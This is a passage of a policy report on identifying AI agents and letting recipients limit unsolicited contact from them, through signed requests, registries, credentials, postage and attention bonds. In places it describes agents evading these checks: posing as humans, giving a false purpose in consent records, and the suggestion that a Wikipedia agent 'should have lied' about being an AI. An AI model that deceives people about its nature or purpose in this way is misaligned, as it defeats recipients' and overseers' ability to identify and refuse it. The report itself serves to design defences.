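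With a record naming Sage, complaints about the Christmas emails would have gone to Sage instead of Anthropic. But at least four sessions contributed to the email to Pike, so an identifier that lasted for one session would have changed several times before the email was sent. A recipient who wants to refuse further contact needs an identifier that stays the same across sessions, and preferably one that can be traced to the operator, since the same operator may run a hundred agents.

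Anyone can copy a plain identifier, so it needs a signature or some other proof that it is genuine. An operator who runs an openly released model at home also has no company to issue an identifier. They could issue their own, but the record would contain whatever they chose to write.

### Proof that a principal gave permission

Authenticated delegation ties an agent to the user it acts for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds it on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one service with an account from another and give an app limited access without sharing a password. The design uses three digital tokens. The first, issued by a provider the user already logs in with, confirms who the user is. The second describes the agent. The third records that the user has authorised the agent, for which purposes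 and until when. A website that trusts the login provider can check all three.

If the tenant from the earlier example authorises an agent to ask landlords about pets until Friday, a letting website could verify that a real account holder gave that permission. It could then reject the agent on Saturday, or at any time if the agent started advertising loans. NIST, the US standards institute, has likewise argued that agents should have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system operating them.

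The weakness of such tokens is that they can grant very broad permission. Sage could have issued a valid token for "do random acts of kindness", and Pike's mail server could have verified it, but that would not have shown whether anyone at Sage had chosen Pike as a recipient. Narrower permissions would be more informative, but people who have to approve every small step soon stop reading what they approve. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes this "consent fatigue" as a problem for fast-moving agents, and counts agents passing their authority to other agents as another. Ordinary email also has no agreed place for such a token, so the recipient's software could not reliably find it.

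### A signed web request, from key to verification

The most developed proposal comes from the Web Bot Auth group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which is designing a way for automated programs to sign the requests they send to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

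Suppose a company runs agents that fill in contact forms, and one of them visits the website of a small museum.

1. **The company creates two keys.** These are long numbers with a mathematical link. The private key makes signatures and stays secret. The public key can check signatures but cannot make them.
2. **It publishes the public key.** The company places the key in a file at a standard location on its own website, with the dates between which the key is valid. In the draft's example, that period is 30 days.
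3. **The agent prepares its request.** Its software lists what the signature will cover, which must include the company's web address and at least the name of the museum's site. It adds the current time, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the public key and a tag for the protocol.
4. **It signs.** The software calculates the signature from these items with the private key and sends everything in three extra headers.
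5. **The museum's server finds the key.** It reads the company's web address in the request and fetches the key file from there, unless it already has a recent copy. It picks out the key that matches the fingerprint.
6. **It verifies the signature.** If someone has altered any of the covered items, or signed with a different private key, the check fails. The server also looks at the expiry time.
7. **The museum decides what to do.** It may let the agent in, limit how often it returns or block it. The protocol leaves this choice to the website.

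The museum now knows that whoever signed the request held a key published at the company's address. It can recognise the same address next week, even if the company has replaced its keys, and can stop every request signed in that address's name with one block. Many site owners currently rely on the name a program gives itself, which anyone can copy, or on its numerical internet address, which may belong to a cloud provider with thousands of customers.

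### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature does not show that the museum wanted to hear from the agent or that anything in the message is true. Meunier and Major state that it also does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. As with DKIM, a spammer can pass the check by buying a domain, and the draft is not designed to prevent this. It is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise their programs.

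The signature does not have to cover the text typed into the contact form. If it covers only the site's name and the signer's address, someone who captures the request can attach the same signature to different text and send it to the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, and the signature in their example lasts about three hours. A company can prevent this reuse by signing a digest of the text, a short code that changes if the text does, but the draft makes that optional because most automated requests only fetch a page.

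If someone steals the private key, the company can only delete the public key from its file and wait for websites to refresh their copies. With the settings in the draft's example, that could take a day.

The design covers web traffic but not email. An agent that writes through Gmail's website could sign its requests to Google, but the email's recipient would not see the signature unless Google passed the information on. For unsolicited messages, the scheme is therefore mainly useful on contact forms and discussion sites. IETF's *Web Bot Auth* charter also rules out authenticating the end user, so the scheme identifies the agent or the company behind it and leaves identifying the user to other standards.

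### Where the IETF and NIST work stands

The IETF approved the group's charter on 23 October 2025 and set April 2026 as the date for sending finished technical specifications to the Internet Engineering Steering Group for review. The work is behind schedule, and the group adopted Meunier and Major's text as a working draft only on 1 September 2026. Advice on how to run the system was due in August, but the group's page listed no document for it. The current draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it. Even if it becomes a standard, websites would not have to use it.

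A companion proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a file in which an agent's provider publishes its identity, purpose and keys, and how many requests to expect. That information could help a museum decide which agents to admit. But the charter excludes tracking or scoring the reputation of particular bots, so someone else would have to judge whether the provider's description is accurate.

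In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). It supports industry-led standards and does not impose rules. Earlier that month, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST had asked companies what information an agent's identity must contain, whether it should be fixed or change with each task, and how to issue and revoke keys.

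More than 600 responses arrived. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a talk given on 10 November, still described the resulting demonstration project as "planned". Even when it starts, the project may not do much for people contacted by unknown agents, such as a philosopher who gets an unexpected email from one. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that the project covers agents inside organisations and does not aim to identify outside agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may.

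### Registries that turn unregistered agents away

A signature leads to a web address, but a recipient with a complaint needs a person or company. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry, independent of the companies that deploy agents, that would tie each agent to at least one identified legal person. Software would check the agent's legal limits whenever it acted, and revoking its authority would stop the agent. They want organisations to admit only registered agents.

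The FCC's database of telephone companies works in a similar way, but an expelled company can come back under a new name. A registry of agents would have the same weakness. To deter this, it would need to check who owns each company and set a high enough fee or a long enough wait for new registrations. These measures would also burden a student with 306 lines of code.

Refusing unregistered agents works best where access is denied by default. A business that lets agents place orders through a special interface can require a registration number from each one. A mailbox accepts messages from anybody, so an email provider would first have to tell unregistered agents apart from people. An agent that signs itself "Dave" and writes from a normal account would get through. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits, and for unsolicited email they may be the senders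 who matter most.

### Credentials that prove a sender is a person

Another approach is to have people prove that they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that lets people do this without revealing who they are or letting different websites link their activity. An issuer gives each person at most one.

For example, a government office might check someone's passport and put a credential on their phone. When a website requires proof, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The website receives a pseudonym that stays the same on that site but differs on every other site. Even if the website and the government compared their records, they could not work out who the person was. The website can still limit each person to one account, so an operator who wanted 27,000 accounts would need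 credentials from 27,000 people.

The credential proves that a person is behind the account, but not that a person wrote the message. Its holder can sell it or let an agent use it. If there are several issuers, one person may collect several credentials. Recipients can infer little from a missing credential until nearly everybody has one. A mail company that demanded one too early would shut out people without passports or suitable phones, some of whom would benefit most from an agent's help.

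Adler and colleagues also suggest that people could use their credentials to vouch for AI assistants without giving their names. This may be the more promising use for letters to strangers, because a recipient could accept mail from an agent with a real person behind it, and that person would find it hard to pose as many people.

### The case for an entitlement to use agents

Most of these schemes help others control an agent, but Pattison and colleagues start from the interests of the person using it. They argue that someone who sends an agent to a website claims no new right, because the agent is only a means of using access the person already has. They compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient, since ignoring the relative means ignoring the patient. They also compare it to a browser, arguing that a website should not require readers to use a particular one.

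Pattison and colleagues argue that although websites can stop customers from sharing an account with friends, it doesn't follow that they can refuse agents. A friend gets something they would otherwise have paid for, whereas an agent is not a lost customer. This argument is convincing for an agent that does one person's shopping, but weaker for an iLands agent that earns money to pay for its own computing, because it is less clear whose access that agent is using.

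Pattison and colleagues' transparency principle would require agents to name their principals and websites to disclose which agents they admit, which they block and why. At present a website can slow an agent down without telling anyone, and the agent's user may blame the agent. Pattison and colleagues suggest that the FTC could treat such secret blocking as deceptive if it affects which services people pay for.

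Their last principle limits what websites may do to agents. A restriction should address a concrete risk, be no stricter than its aim requires, and not do more harm than good. Websites may restrict agents to limit server load, prevent fraud, protect other people's privacy or preserve spaces meant for humans, such as support groups, but not to keep customers locked in or protect a company's own agent from competition.

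US law does not give users this entitlement. Pattison and colleagues describe the preliminary injunction in Amazon's case against Perplexity as moving towards a test that requires an agent to have permission from both the user and the website. Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 that comes close to their proposals.

The argument also applies better to websites than to inboxes. A large platform has power over its users, which is a good reason to make it justify its restrictions. Pike has no such power over the people who write to him. He may ignore a person's letter for any reason or none, and the delegation principle gives an agent no stronger claim to his attention than the person it acts for.

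### Anonymity for the principal

People are free to write to strangers without giving their names. An employee might want to warn a journalist about an employer, or a patient might want to ask a laboratory about an embarrassing disease. If every agent had to name its principal, these people would lose that freedom when they used an agent to write. A public key tied to one individual could also let websites track that person across the web, so Meunier and Major recommend keys that represent a company or a role.

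Pattison and colleagues sensibly propose that, when a user could have acted anonymously, the agent should show that somebody authorised it without showing who. Personhood credentials could supply that proof. Alternatively, a login provider could know the user's name and disclose it only under a court order.

A recipient can also stop the letters without knowing a name, by blocking a pseudonym that stays the same, provided that the principal cannot easily get another. Someone whom an agent has defrauded does need a name, which favours the court order. In Europe, data protection law already requires a business that writes to a stranger to identify itself, so this objection mainly concerns private individuals.

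### Control by a few verifying companies

Few small websites will check signatures themselves, and many will rely on a company such as Cloudflare, which already handles traffic between a great many sites and their visitors. If two or three such companies decide which signers to trust, an agent they reject will be shut out of much of the web. Cloudflare also sells email services for agents, so it could have a commercial interest in which signers are trusted.

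The IETF's *DRAFT Charter* for the group warned against new "choke points" around the identity of programs other than browsers, and the approved charter asks the group to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". Meunier and Major's design needs no central gatekeeper, because anyone can publish a key on their own website without asking permission or joining a list, and any website can do the checking itself.

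Gatekeepers may appear anyway, as they have with email. Anyone can sign mail with DKIM, but a few mailbox providers still decide whose correctly signed mail reaches the inbox. The best answer is to regulate those decisions as well as the signatures. The duty on websites to disclose whom they block would be a start if it also covered the companies that block on their behalf. A rejected operator would at least learn the reason and could challenge it.

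### Honest agents that get blocked

An agent that says it is an AI is easier to block than one that does not. Tenner, a correspondent of Bruce Schneier, complained about this, and Pattison and colleagues give a clearer example. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Anthropic's Claude, began editing and creating Wikipedia pages. When volunteers questioned it, it disclosed that it was an AI, and they banned it. An operator who wanted the agent to keep editing might conclude that it should have lied.

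Pattison and colleagues defend the ban because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who review pages. Wikipedia also has an approval process that an honest operator can use. Blocking a declared agent is reasonable here, as it is for a person who wants no letters from machines. The objection is stronger for sites that would admit a few well-behaved agents but block all agents because they cannot tell which ones are well-behaved.

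Signed requests could help those sites, because the server can check a signature before it shows a captcha or blocks a data centre's address, which it can't do with Tenner's label. A site could let signed agents post twenty times a day and reject all posts from unsigned visitors from data centres, which would give honest operators a reason to sign.

But a site has to choose to offer that advantage. Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is a bot or has something to hide, and their draft gives websites no grounds for treating unsigned visitors worse. This protects ordinary people, who will never sign anything, but it also means that an agent able to pass for a person loses nothing by not signing unless the site gives signed visitors something in return.

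## Proposals for giving recipients control over contact from agents

A signature can show which platform an agent came from, but it does not stop further messages. Other proposals would let people refuse contact from agents, limit it or charge for it. Some rely on the sender to respect a refusal. In others, the recipient's mail provider delivers a message only if the sender has met a condition, so it matters less whether the sender wants to comply.

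### One refusal for a whole platform

A hosting platform can keep one list of everybody who has refused contact and check the recipient of each outgoing message against it. Ordinary software should do this check after the model has written the message, because a model may forget or misread an instruction. The platform should add people to the list whether they refuse in a reply or by clicking a link. iLands already lets people refuse contact from all its agents at once.

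Many senders offer no such link. Heer (2026), in *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox, Too*, describes getting AI-written pitches every day and having to reply to each one to decline it, because he is not on a mailing list he could leave. One sender had written three times since early October, each time about a new app. Where US law applies, even a single commercial email must include a way to opt out, so some of these senders are probably breaking an existing rule.

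A platform-wide refusal still covers only one company, so a philosopher whom agents on 50 platforms find may have to refuse 50 times.

### A shared do-not-contact list

A list shared by all platforms would let people refuse contact from agents in advance, as the Do Not Call Registry does for sales calls. The FTC rejected such a list for email in 2004 because spammers could have used it to find working addresses, even if it contained only hashes of the addresses.

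Another cryptographic method makes guessing harder. To check an address, a platform's server converts it into a number *h*, raises it to a secret random power *r*, and sends the result, *h*ʳ, to the registry. The registry cannot recover the address from this number. It raises the number to its own secret power *k* and returns *h*ʳᵏ. The server then undoes *r*, which leaves *h*ᵏ, and looks for that code in the registry's published list. The arithmetic uses a system of numbers in which nobody can feasibly work out *k* from *h* and *h*ᵏ.

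Nobody can turn a guessed address into a code without asking the registry, so the registry can count requests and cut off anyone who makes too many. It also never learns whom a platform's agents are writing to. But a large platform needs a high limit. iLands would need 77,508 requests a day for each of its agents to write to one new person daily, and a dishonest company with the same limit could test a million guessed addresses in 13 days. The registry could admit only companies whose owners it has identified, and add plausible addresses that nobody uses to the list. An honest platform would find these addresses on the list and not write to them, so a message to one from an agent would reveal that its platform was dishonest.

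Even a secure list does not stop an operator who never checks it. It also blocks letters that people would have wanted. A landlord who joins the list to avoid sales pitches will not hear from a tenant's agent, although the tenant can still write directly.

### Published preferences and the Anumati proposal

A published preference can be more specific than a list. A scientist might write beside her address that she welcomes questions about her data, wants no sales offers, and will read at most two letters from agents a month. An agent that found the address there would almost certainly see the notice. But nothing would force the agent to obey it, and some web crawlers already ignore similar instructions in robots.txt files.

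Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, proposes a way to record whether an agent followed such terms. The name is Sanskrit for "consent", and the proposal concerns agents that use one another's services. Kadaboina had previously built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each customer had accepted. The median time on the acceptance screen was under four seconds, so the records proved acceptance but not understanding. Anumati therefore uses three kinds of record:

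- A policy document lists the service's rules as separate clauses, each of which permits, forbids or requires something. A version number and a digital fingerprint settle any later argument about the wording.
- A consent record contains the visiting agent's response to every clause, including whether it understood the clause and whether it disputes it. The service blocks only the functions that a disputed clause governs.
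- An adherence event is an entry that the agent makes before each action, giving the clause it considered, its decision and its reasons.

The agent must consent again whenever the policy, its model or its tools change. In a demonstration with two agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the policy forbade combining customers' data to profile their behaviour. The software blocked a request whose stated purpose was profiling and allowed one whose stated purpose was statistical analysis. But the visiting agent stated the purpose itself, so a dishonest agent could have given "statistical analysis" both times. Similarly, the service cannot verify what the agent reports about its model and tools, as Kadaboina acknowledges.

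The same records could accompany email. If an agent had recorded that a thank-you email was allowed because it was not marketing, a regulator could later see where the agent's reasoning went wrong. However, to make the records compulsory, a mail provider that could not tell agents from people would have to reject all email without them, including email from people.

### Limits per recipient

A mail provider can avoid that problem by limiting all first messages from strangers. *An Address, a Key and a Message* (randogoth, 2026) describes smolmail, a new mail protocol whose servers cannot read encrypted messages and so cannot filter them by content. Mail from someone the recipient has not accepted goes to a separate "Requests" folder, which limits how much can arrive and how fast. If the recipient accepts the sender, the sender's server gets a token that allows the next message into the normal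 inbox.

Limiting how many letters from strangers a folder accepts each week protects people's time however many agents there are, but it does not select the best letters. If 40 strangers write in a week and the folder accepts three at random, a useful letter has a 7.5% chance of getting in. If it accepts the first three, letters from the fastest agents get in, and someone could fill the folder on purpose to keep others out.

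Recipients could have their own agents screen messages. DB Pro's founder, Jay, imagines one that asks the sender follow-up questions or declines for him. At the prices used earlier, a small model can read a letter and its instructions, about 1,000 tokens in all, for a hundredth of a cent, a fifth of what the letter cost to write. Jay expects an arms race in which senders try to look more human, until typos become valuable as a sign that a person typed the message. A screening agent can also reject a letter its owner would have wanted, and the owner may never find out.

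### Human approval before first contact

A platform could instead hold each first message until a person has approved it, as Sage now asks its agents to do. The tenant would have to read only one letter. An operator who spends a minute checking each of 10,000 letters would need 167 hours, the same time the recipients would spend reading them at that pace. Approval therefore ties the sender's effort to the recipients' time again, but only if the person approving the letters reads them. If the operator spent four seconds on each, as customers did in Kadaboina's earlier system, approving them all would take 11 hours.

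Someone who receives a message from an agent cannot see whether anyone approved it. In an essay proposing an experiment on agents' access to inboxes, Kgomo argues that an agent's right to write first should come with a verifiable account of its delegation. From this account, the recipient would learn that an agent is writing, who authorized it, what it is authorized to do, and how to reach someone who can stop it or answer for it. Kgomo imagines attaching the account to email as a stamp that can be traced to a human.

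He also separates three questions that people tend to confuse when a letter is polite: whether it is relevant, whether the recipient invited it, and whether the sender respects a refusal. He points out that only observation can settle the last, so an experiment with such stamps would have to follow senders after recipients had refused. The published cases rarely do this.

### Computational postage

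In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring senders to spend computing time instead of money. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, by Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, restates the rule for senders the recipient doesn't know, who must attach proof of a calculation made for that recipient and that message. The calculation might take a typical computer ten seconds. Someone who sends a few emails a day would hardly notice, but a spammer who sends millions would need many more computers.

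Adam Back invented a similar scheme independently in 1997. As Back (2002), in *Hashcash*, explains, the sender has to find a text whose hash begins with a certain number of zeros:

1. The sender's computer writes a line containing the recipient's address, the time and a random starting value.
2. It calculates the hash of the line. If the hash does not begin with enough zeros, it changes the value and tries again.
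3. When it succeeds, it attaches the line to the email as a stamp.
4. The recipient's computer calculates the hash once, checks the address and the time, and looks in a record of used stamps to make sure that this one is new.

Each binary digit of a hash is zero half the time, so a stamp with *k* zeros takes 2ᵏ attempts to find on average. A stamp with twenty zeros takes about a million attempts to find and one calculation to check.

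In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) estimated that the puzzle would have to limit each computer to 2,000 emails a day, or one every 43 seconds, to make spam unprofitable. But spammers also used other people's computers. If they controlled a million of them, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would require a limit of 250 a day per computer, or 346 seconds of work per email.

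The average computer sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, but some people sent far more. Laurie and Clayton examined a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The stricter limit would have stopped about 1.6% of them from sending some of their mail. Many people also switched on their computers just before writing several emails, and 13% would have reached the limit if it were applied hourly.

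Stamps that take 43 seconds to compute would barely deter an AI agent. Laurie and Clayton put the cost of running a computer at about $1 a day, so each stamp would cost a twentieth of a cent, as much as it now costs to have a small model draft a letter. The stamps would raise the cost of 10,000 letters from $5 to $10. A service for agents already uses such a puzzle as an entry test. According to Product Hunt's *Atomic Mail Agentic*, an agent that solves it gets an inbox in about 30 seconds, without a captcha or a credit card.

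### The attention bond

*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed requiring strangers to deposit money, called an attention bond, before their first message is delivered. The recipient announces the amount in advance and, after reading the message, either returns the money or keeps it. A considerate sender would usually get it back. Senders whom the recipient accepts can write again without a bond.

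Sending pays if

value of a reply × chance of a reply > cost of sending + chance that the recipient keeps the bond × bond

Suppose an agent offers research for $20, which makes a favourable reply worth that much. Finding a recipient and writing the letter costs $0.18, the lower end of what Jha and colleagues paid per run, and the recipient asks for a bond of $1. The agent can send careful letters, to people who evidently need the research, or careless ones, to anyone with an address.

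| | Careful letter | Careless letter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a favourable reply | 5% | 1% |
| Expected income | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Cost of sending | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| Chance that the recipient keeps the bond | 10% | 90% |
| Expected profit without a bond | $0.82 | $0.02 |
| Expected profit with a bond | $0.72 | −$0.88 |

Without a bond, careless letters earn two cents each, so senders profit by sending as many as possible. With the bond, careless letters are profitable only if recipients keep fewer than 2% of the deposits, while careful letters are profitable unless recipients keep more than 82%. If a reply brought in only $8, the amount paid in Bronsdon's *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (2026), a careful letter would still earn 12 cents.

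The bond makes the sender, who knows what the letter contains, judge in advance whether the recipient will mind. It also works for letters that sell nothing. Rob Pike would have received a dollar, though he would probably have thought no better of the letter. Loder and colleagues show that bonds can sometimes do better than a perfect filter, because the filter blocks every unwanted letter, including those whose senders would gladly have paid for the recipient's time.

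However, recipients may charge too much. In the simplest version of the model, the expected payment that is best for everyone together equals the average cost of reading a letter minus its average value to the reader. If reading costs 50 cents' worth of time and the letter is worth 10 cents, the best expected payment is 40 cents. A recipient who maximizes their own gain instead sets the expected payment halfway between this figure and the largest profit a sender could make. If that profit is 82 cents, the expected payment is 61 cents, and some worthwhile letters are never sent.

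A recipient could also keep every bond, even for letters they liked. Loder and colleagues suggest several reasons to return the money instead. Returning it shows the sender that the interest is mutual, a reputation for returning it attracts others who could not afford to lose it, and senders with limited time may prefer recipients who charge less. These reasons are fairly convincing for a freelancer who wants commissions, but less so for someone who wants no letters at all.

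### Why postage did not spread

A sender gains nothing from adding a stamp until recipients ask for one, and a recipient who requires stamps loses mail from everyone without the software to make them. Adam Back therefore made Hashcash stamps optional and used them only to help filters avoid rejecting legitimate mail. Filters also reduced the need for stronger measures. By 2004, the best commercial filters let through only about six spam messages for every hundred legitimate emails, according to Laurie and Clayton.

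Hijacked computers were a more basic problem, and CircleID reports that Dwork herself agreed they had made proof-of-work unusable. Requiring it only for introductions would have spared most honest senders. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that this might change the calculation, but expected many complications. *Will Proof-of-Work Die a Green Death?* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2009) discusses another objection, the energy it would use. On Laurie and Clayton's figures, putting a stamp that took 43 seconds to compute on every legitimate email outside mailing lists would have used about 900 megawatts around the clock, roughly the output of a large power station.

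Bonds need a payment system as well. John Levine calculated in *Attention Bonds* (Internet and e-mail policy and practice, 2008) that if one email in a hundred involved a bond, the system would have to handle about a thousand times as many transactions as PayPal then did. He expected criminals to issue bonds from fake banks, or to trick people into writing to them and keep the deposits. A $2 bond would also take much of a week's spending money from someone in an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, if they could buy one at all. Bonds also require a system that can reliably identify senders, and such a system could judge them by their reputation without any payments.

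Lim (2008) warned in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* that hijacked computers might defeat bonds too, presumably because a criminal could spend the computer owner's money. Rao and Reiley caution more generally that such proposals may wrongly assume that spammers cannot adapt (abstract reproduced in Market Designer's *The Economics of Spam by Rao and Reiley*, 2012).

### Agents that hold their own money

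An agent with its own funds can post a bond without a person logging in to approve each payment, which removes one practical obstacle. *Proof of Personhood* describes x402, a protocol that lets agents pay a small sum with each request to a website. It points out that if a thousand fake agents can each pay a millionth of a cent, the payment proves nothing unless someone can verify who is behind them. A $1 bond is less vulnerable to this problem, because a thousand fake agents would need $1,000.

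Bonds would be expensive for agents like those on iLands. A $1 bond is worth more than four days of an average agent's running time, according to the founder's figures, which Smith (2026) shared. An agent with the smallest starting balance, $3, would have a 73% chance of losing all of it if it sent three of the careless letters in the example, and a 0.1% chance if it sent three careful ones.

That gives such an agent a strong reason to choose its recipients well, as long as the agent itself bears the loss. iLands was already covering much of its agents' computing cost and could refund their lost bonds too. A company that earns $50 from each sale might treat bonds as an ordinary advertising expense, while the loss would matter to the tenant or the patient with a rare disease. Recipients might also hesitate to keep a bond if the agent warned in its letter that it would stop running without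 the money.

### Agents in private chats

An agent that reads someone's messages to plan a holiday with friends also reads what the friends wrote, even if it never contacts them. Fight for the Future's *AI SNITCHES*, an open letter to Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, demands a "Private Mode" that would be the default for private chats and would let any participant ban all agents from the conversation. Where agents were allowed, they would have to declare themselves and be as visible as a human participant, and everyone in the chat would have to consent before an agent sent the chat's contents to a server. A "Human Only Mode" would let people block all agents from their own device with one click.

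This is an opt-in rule, and the case for it is stronger than for email because the participants chose whom to talk to. It is hard to enforce because people cannot see what is running on a friend's phone. Fight for the Future gives the example of Microsoft Recall, which saves images of the screen, including messages that someone else sent in confidence. A chat app therefore needs operating system makers to help enforce a ban, which is a good reason to address the letter to them. A blanket ban could also stop a blind participant from using an agent to read the chat aloud, so the rule would need an exception for agents that keep the messages on the device.

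### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Burden on the recipient | Burden on useful senders | Resistance to senders who ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-wide unsubscribe | One refusal per platform, after a first letter | Very small | None outside the platform |
| Shared do-not-contact list | Joining once | Cannot write to anyone listed | Low |
| Published preferences | Writing them once | Must read and follow them | Low |
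| Adherence records (Anumati) | Writing the terms | Extra software | Low, since the agent writes its own records |
| Limit per recipient | Sorting a few requests | May lose their place to others | High, if it covers all strangers |
| Human approval | None | Reading each letter | Low, since nobody outside can check |
| Computational postage | None after installing it | Delays for heavy users | Moderate, because of hijacked computers |
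| Attention bond | Setting a price and judging each letter | Money at risk | High, if payments are secure |
| Ban in private chats | None where it is the default | Cannot use agents there | Depends on the operating system |

The schemes that best resist rule-breakers apply to every unknown sender, because mail providers cannot reliably tell which senders are agents. These schemes also burden people who write their own messages. Loder and colleagues cite an experiment in which charging for email made senders more selective, but recipients did not treat the postage as a sign that a message was valuable, so a patient who paid to write to a laboratory might get no more attention for it.

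A mail provider could reduce this burden by letting strangers choose which condition to meet. Someone with a personhood credential could write without paying, and an employee who did not want to use one could post a one-dollar bond. A platform that checked a shared list and took responsibility for its agents could send each recipient a few letters a week without a credential or a bond. Honest operators would benefit from identifying their agents, and an agent that pretended to be a person would still need a credential or a bond.
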